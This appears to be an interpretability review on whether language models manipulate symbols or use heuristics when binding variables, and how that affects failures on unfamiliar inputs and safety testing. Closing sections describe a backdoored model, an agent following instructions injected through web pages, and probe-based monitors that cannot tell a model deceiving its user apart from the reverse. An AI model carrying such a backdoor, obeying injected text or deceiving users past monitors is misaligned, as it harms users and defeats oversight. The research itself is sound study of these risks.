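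A model may also run an algorithm without manipulating symbols. Adding a sixth variable doubles the number of choices to 64, and the 34 neurons don't cover the new choices. A calculator extended to more digits runs the same procedure, but this transformer would have to learn new neurons. In that respect it resembles the network that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. Showing that a model has an algorithm therefore settles less of the dispute than either side tends to assume.

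### A study that could tell the accounts apart

Most of what a decisive study needs already exists in separate papers. Take a program in which b changes its value and the query asks for k:

```
b = 4
q = 3
b = 8
k = 5
m = 1
#k:
```

The researcher also runs a second program, `k = 6, b = 7, q = 2, m = 9, a = 0`, and queries b. Patching the activations at that program's last token into the first program, one layer at a time, can give five different answers.

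| Answer | What the patch carried |
|---|---|
| 3 | the position "second line" |
| 8 | the name b, which the model then looked up correctly |
| 4 | the name b, but the model retrieved the old value |
| 7 | the finished value from the second program |
| 5 | nothing on which the answer depends |

If the answer changed directly from 5 to 7, the model would have looked up the value at an earlier token, and the researcher would have to repeat the patch there. The real programs should have at least 20 variables, because positional signals blur only in longer lists. Their values should be words, since there are only ten digits.

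A researcher would locate the mechanism on one set of programs, then test the same description of it on programs with new names, programs with extra lines at the start, and programs that the model gets wrong. The tests should also put familiar names in places where the model never saw them in training. That requires control over the training data, so the study needs a small model trained from scratch as well as a large language model.

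The researcher should test rival descriptions the same way, giving each the same number of adjustable parameters and requiring each to predict both the intermediate states and the answers on the new programs. If the researcher learns any directions by training, they should also run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search succeeded there too, that would mean it had supplied the structure.

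The strongest evidence for dereferencing would be a range of layers in which the answer is 8 regardless of the variable names, the layout or the length of the list, while queries about other variables still get their old answers. If the answer changed from 8 to the values on neighbouring lines as the list grew, a symbolic description would be only approximate. If the answer were 8 only in the format used in training, the model would have learned a rule about positions in that format.

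## What each answer predicts on unfamiliar inputs, and why it matters for safety

People who use a language model need to know where it will fail, but they seldom need to know whether it manipulates symbols. A symbolic mechanism, a set of heuristics and a mixture of the two can be equally accurate on familiar inputs but fail on different unfamiliar inputs.

### Three patterns of error

A symbolic mechanism takes the same steps whatever the names and values are, so it should fail only on inputs that are too large, such as a chain that needs more steps than the model's layers can carry out or a program with more variables than the model can keep apart. A heuristic fails wherever its assumption is false, even in a two-line program. A mixture like the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, which combines approximate positions with exact words, should become less accurate gradually.

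| Mechanism | Where it fails | How accuracy falls | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| symbolic | long chains or many variables, whatever the names and values | sharply, at a fixed limit | an unfinished result, such as a value from partway along the chain |
| heuristic | any input that breaks its assumption, however short | almost to zero on those inputs, and not at all on others | whatever the heuristic gives |
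| mixture | many variables, long distances, middle positions, similar names | gradually | an old value, or the value of a neighbouring or similarly named variable |

Take a short program whose answer is 8:

```
b = 8
k = 5
q = b
#q:
```

Let the heuristic be "give the number on the first line", which Wu and colleagues' small transformer used for a time. Four changes to the program then lead to these predictions:

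| Change | Right answer | Symbolic | First-line heuristic | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rename b and k to `total1` and `total2` | 8 | 8 | 8 | usually 8, sometimes 5 |
| put 30 other assignments in front | 8 | 8, unless there are too many variables | the number on the new first line | usually 8, sometimes a neighbour's value |
| repeat `b = 8` before the third line | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8, slightly more reliably |
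| insert `b = 3` before the third line | 3 | 3 | 8 | usually 3, sometimes 8 |

The heuristic still works after the renaming and the repetition, so testing only those changes would not reveal it. Repetition should even help a mixture, because two copies of the right value receive more attention than one.

Symbolic mechanisms can also give different answers. If a program sets `q = b` while b is 8 and then sets `b = 3`, q is still 8. A model that copies the value from line to line gets this right, but one that passes along the name b and looks up its value only at the end may answer 3, even though it carries out each lookup correctly. Qwen3-8B would be worth testing for this error because it copies the value only in its late layers.

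A gradual decline in accuracy as chains get longer doesn't rule out a symbolic mechanism, since small errors add up. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a chain of 20 steps succeeds only 67% of the time. A better test is whether errors depend on the names, values and layout.

### Adding one to a binary number

The clearest case of predicting failures from a mechanism is in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023). Zhang, Tigges and colleagues trained small transformers, with two layers to read the input and two to write the output, to add one to a binary number. The task can be solved by a short recursive procedure, which calls itself on a smaller part of the problem. If the last digit is 0, it becomes 1. If the last digit is 1, it becomes 0 and the procedure adds one to the remaining digits. For example, 1011 becomes 1100.

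The transformer learned something else. One attention head in the last layer kept attending to the place just before the digits that flip to 0. To find out what the model does with that place, the researchers interfered while it was writing its answer. When they changed digits it had already written, it could still finish correctly. When they changed the position information of the digit before the flipped ones, it immediately wrote a 1 followed by zeros. They concluded that the model takes two steps:

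1. It works out how long the answer is and where the unchanged part of the number ends.
2. It copies the unchanged part, writes a single 1, and fills the remaining places with zeros.

To add 1 to the binary number 1011, the algorithm copies the first 1, writes another 1 and appends two zeros. This works for any number that contains a 0, because the 1 it writes replaces the last 0. But 111 contains no 0, and the right answer, 1000, has only zeros after its first digit. The algorithm should therefore fail on numbers that consist only of ones, and the model failed on them every time.

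The paper's abstract reports success on 91% of failure cases. In the detailed results, this is the share of all failures in which the answer was one zero short, such as 100 for 111. The researchers based their explanation of the missing zero partly on what they saw the model do on these inputs, so the figure doesn't measure how often they predicted an error before seeing it. The algorithm also identifies a class of inputs on which the model always fails, which is a stronger result.

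Behaviour alone could have suggested the wrong explanation. Among numbers of a given length, the one with only ones needs the most recursive steps, so the failures look like a depth limit, which we would expect from a symbolic mechanism. However, according to the reconstructed algorithm, the model should handle 1011111, which has more ones to flip than 111 but contains a 0.

Small changes in training produced different algorithms. When the digits came in reverse order, the model wrote zeros until it had written its first 1, then copied the rest. To check this, the researchers inserted a 1 too early, and the model switched to copying and finished without a mistake in 93% of cases. With a lower learning rate, the special attention head disappeared. When training was also limited to numbers that need at most three recursive steps, the low-rate model did much worse on the test than the other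 one, despite nearly perfect training accuracy. A prediction based on one trained model may therefore not hold for another with the same design.

The same researchers trained models to list the contents of a tree. In the tree `a (c) (t)`, a is at the top, with c to its left and t to its right. One standard order lists the top first, giving "a c t", which is also the order on the page, so a model can ignore the brackets. Another goes from left to right, giving "c a t", which requires keeping track of the nesting. On trees with new shapes, models succeeded at the first task and failed completely at the second. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), which covers the same two tasks, concludes that the models learn non-recursive programs that break on edge cases or at new depths. It also reports that large language models tend to learn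 non-recursive rules from examples in a prompt.

### Later predictions

Predictions of this kind are still rare. Tang and colleagues predicted that models would lose track of objects in certain arrangements of boxes, and then confirmed it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict the behaviour of a population of models.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. In the training data, every string either was properly nested, like `(())`, or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could learn either to check the nesting or to compare the counts. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. The researchers then tested them on strings like `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Some models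 rejected these strings, as the nesting rule requires, and others accepted them, as comparing the counts would predict.

A third group accepted unfamiliar strings if they began with an opening bracket. These models can't have relied on this heuristic for familiar strings, because it accepts half of those that should be rejected. The researchers suspect that it is left over from early training and that the models suppress it only on familiar inputs. The small transformer that follows variable assignments similarly kept its first-line shortcut.

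Some models had attention heads that tracked where a string breaks the nesting rule. The researchers could use these heads to predict, from familiar strings alone, which models would usually apply the rule to unfamiliar ones. But ablation showed that some of these heads work against the rule, and its effects on familiar strings were only weakly related to its effects on unfamiliar ones. So a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it, and a causal test on familiar inputs may be a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. However, in an experiment by Jing Huang and colleagues that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues cite, features that affected the answer on familiar inputs predicted errors on unfamiliar ones better than features that did not.

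A circuit can also explain a model's successes without explaining its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) points out that a circuit may give the right answer where the full model gives a wrong one. Such a circuit performs part of the task but omits whatever caused the model's mistake, so it cannot help diagnose the error.

These cases show that researchers can use knowledge of a mechanism to predict failures, but they don't show how often such predictions succeed. Most of the cases come from small networks on tasks where the researchers already knew the likely rules, and failed predictions are less likely to be published.

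### Asking the same question in other words

For large models, most of the evidence about unfamiliar inputs comes from rewording problems. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from 2024, turned school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models did worse when only the numbers changed. A symbolic mechanism would not explain this drop unless the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

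The models of 2024 are now well out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a simple rule for rearranging text. The questions come in groups of four that need the same skill and logic but differ in names, clause order or image layout. Each model answered every question six times.

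The five best models gave the right answer 96–98% of the time on a single try. Their estimated chance of getting all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers, averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some drop is inevitable, since 16 correct answers are harder to get than one. If a model is right with probability *p* each time and its errors are independent,

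chance of 16 correct answers = p¹⁶

With *p* = 0.97, this is only 61%. The models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try.

The mistakes cluster mostly within single questions, not within groups. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a group, they were usually on just one of the four versions. Different models often failed on the same version, and in one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models did. A mechanism that responded only to the logic of a question would treat all four versions alike.

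However, this is weak evidence about variables, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may still reason correctly with the number it gets. On groups without images, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83–97% of the time. Heuristics account for some of the remaining errors. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered a more familiar question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

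Written reasoning made a large difference on symbolic tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score for 16 correct answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. This fits the evidence that models handle variables better when they can write down intermediate values.

The failure rates don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one older model had made a mistake. When people answered the original version of each question, 91% of their answers were right, but nobody tested them for consistency.

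### Proofs and the models that researchers have opened

Kelly and colleagues contrast these simple mistakes with mathematical results that AI helped produce in the same year. They mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and a formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The two findings are compatible. A proof search can make many attempts and needs only one success, and a proof checker rejects every faulty step. An assistant that manages someone's accounts has to be right every time, often with nothing to check its work. The proofs show that AI systems can keep long, highly structured arguments in order when they can write them down and check them. They are much weaker evidence about how the models bind variables in their activations.

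The circuits that researchers have found come from models other than the ones that found the proofs. The largest model had 72 billion weights in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments and 70 billion in Tang and colleagues', and both studies looked at short answers without written reasoning. Outside researchers can't patch the activations of a model whose weights are secret, so its developer would have to run or permit such experiments.

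Besides secrecy, scale and complexity are obstacles. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic analysis takes much more time and computing power on large models, and that complex behaviour involves interactions over long stretches of generated text. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings remain largely unknown. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, so an early mistake can lead to others, and the relevant computation may be spread across steps.

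Researchers can still draw hypotheses from the smaller models, such as the mistakes that Tang and colleagues predicted with their boxes. It is not yet known whether the newest models still make such mistakes, though behavioural tests could partly answer this.

### How far a safety test reaches

Developers test a model on a sample of situations before releasing it, and rely on the results for situations they haven't tested. How far they can rely on those results depends on the mechanism the model uses.

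If the model manipulates symbols, a few names and values can stand for all the others, and testers should concentrate on the longest chains and the largest numbers of variables. If it uses a heuristic, testers can't infer anything about one class of inputs from good results on another, and more tests of the same kind don't help much. For example, only 17 of the 131,071 positive integers with up to 17 binary digits consist entirely of ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 88% of the time. If the model does some of both, testers need to measure how accuracy declines with length, position and similar names, because a pass at one length doesn't guarantee a pass at twice that length.

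Experiments have shown that ordinary accuracy tests can miss such differences. The bracket models were almost equally accurate on familiar strings but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, models that had learned which tokens fill which role failed when the roles were reversed, while models with a more abstract rule did not. But these experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, and none tested behaviour related to safety.

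It is reasonable to infer that safety behaviour can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer wants an agent to obey its owner and ignore instructions in the web pages it reads. If the owner's message always comes first in training and testing, the agent may learn to obey whatever comes first. It would pass every test and then follow a stranger's instructions in a program that puts the web page before the owner's message. An agent that bound "owner" to the right person would not be affected by the order. Testers could check whether an agent relies on order by rearranging the messages.

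*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes using knowledge of mechanisms to write such tests, and regards successful prediction as the strongest evidence that researchers understand a model. The study of binary numbers shows how this could work. Researchers reconstruct the algorithm, work out which inputs it can't handle, and add those inputs to the test. This can find particular failures but can't prove there are no others. Barez and colleagues also warn that even a causally tested mechanism doesn't automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, and that an intervention that works in one model may not work in another.

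### Files, accounts and permissions

An agent that works with files and accounts constantly has to bind names to attributes. Suppose it reads that Ana can edit the payroll folder and Ben can only view it. If a later message withdraws Ana's permission and she then asks for a change to the folder, the agent should refuse.

If the agent manipulates symbols, it should make mistakes only when there are too many people, folders and changes to track. An agent that relies on a heuristic such as "managers may edit" would fail even with one manager and one folder, if that manager had no permission. An agent that uses a mixture might confuse Ana with Anna, give Ben the permission of the next person on the list, or act on a permission Ana no longer has. These mistakes should become more common as the list grows, especially for people in the middle of it.

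Researchers have demonstrated several of these errors in simple texts. Models answer with old values after many updates, confuse similar names, and can get one box's contents wrong after something is removed from another. Even advanced commercial models can lose track of parcels in a long log. None of these experiments involved a real agent with real permissions, so it is an inference that such errors could lead an agent to delete the wrong file.

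Records of an agent's mistakes would help test whether binding errors cause them. If they do, an agent that changes the wrong file should tend to choose one with a similar name or one mentioned close to the right file. It should also make fewer mistakes when the current permissions appear just before the request. If the wrong files are unrelated to the right one, the cause is probably something else, such as misunderstanding the task.

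Developers can take precautions before this question is answered. Ordinary software can store the permissions and block any action they don't allow, whatever the model has concluded. The agent can also look up the current permission before each action instead of relying on text it read earlier. Both measures still depend on binding, because the model has to give the right name. If it looks up Ben when Ana made the request, the software will return Ben's permissions instead of Ana's. And if the agent is allowed to edit two folders, a permission check won't stop it from changing the wrong one.

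### Reading bound facts from activations

Research on binding has also produced a possible monitoring tool. A model may give a false answer even though its activations contain the right one, for example because someone has tampered with its prompt or training. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attempt to read facts directly from the model's activations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method should recover which job each person has.

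A propositional probe does this in two stages. Linear probes first find the names, countries, occupations and foods in a text. The method then pairs each attribute with the name whose activations match it best in a binding subspace, which has 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in Tulu-2-13b's activations. To check that the model uses this subspace, the researchers swapped its contents between two names, and the model then swapped their attributes.

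They built the probes on texts written from a fixed template and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. Each text described two people with three attributes each, so there were six facts to recover. The score is the number of facts in both the recovered list and the true list, divided by the number in at least one of them. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact.

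| Test | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| stories, with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish translations, model with a backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only under certain conditions. Here it made all the model's answers wrong, but the probes still recovered many of the facts. The probes were also more accurate than the model's answers in a test of gender bias. When the researchers replaced the binding subspace with random directions, the score on stories fell to 0.32, so the probes relied on the binding information and not just the right words.

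This shows that activations can hold correctly bound facts while the output is wrong, but it is still far from a working monitor. The probes recovered all six facts in 55% of the stories, but in only 9% of the Spanish texts with the backdoored model. The possible names and attributes came from short, fixed lists. In a text with three people, the method didn't clearly separate the second from the third, and Feng and colleagues suggest that it may be too noisy for more than two. The instruction to answer the opposite is also a mild test, because a model has to work out the true answer to reverse it. All the facts came from the text, and reading a model's own plans would be a different task.

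A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, but a monitor for deception by the model should flag only the first. Dawlah and colleagues use this pair to explain why they tested a small part of the residual stream that translates easily into words and has been proposed for monitoring. At the end of a sentence, a probe on that part identified a person's role with only 57–59% accuracy, compared with 98–99% for the full residual stream. A probe on a random part of the same size did slightly better than one on the proposed part. A monitor that reads only the proposed part would therefore probably detect "deceive", "model" and "user", but not who deceives whom. This is an inference, since the test sentences were about doctors, nurses and other ordinary people.

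Reading the full residual stream would not solve the problem by itself. Dawlah and colleagues also trained probes on some pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, and tested them on others, such as driver and passenger. Accuracy was 59–64% at the token for the person, compared with 50% for guessing. It was about 28% at the end of the sentence, so the probes usually reversed the roles there. We therefore can't yet trust a monitor trained on who treats whom among doctors and nurses to tell whether a model is deceiving its user or the user is deceiving the model.
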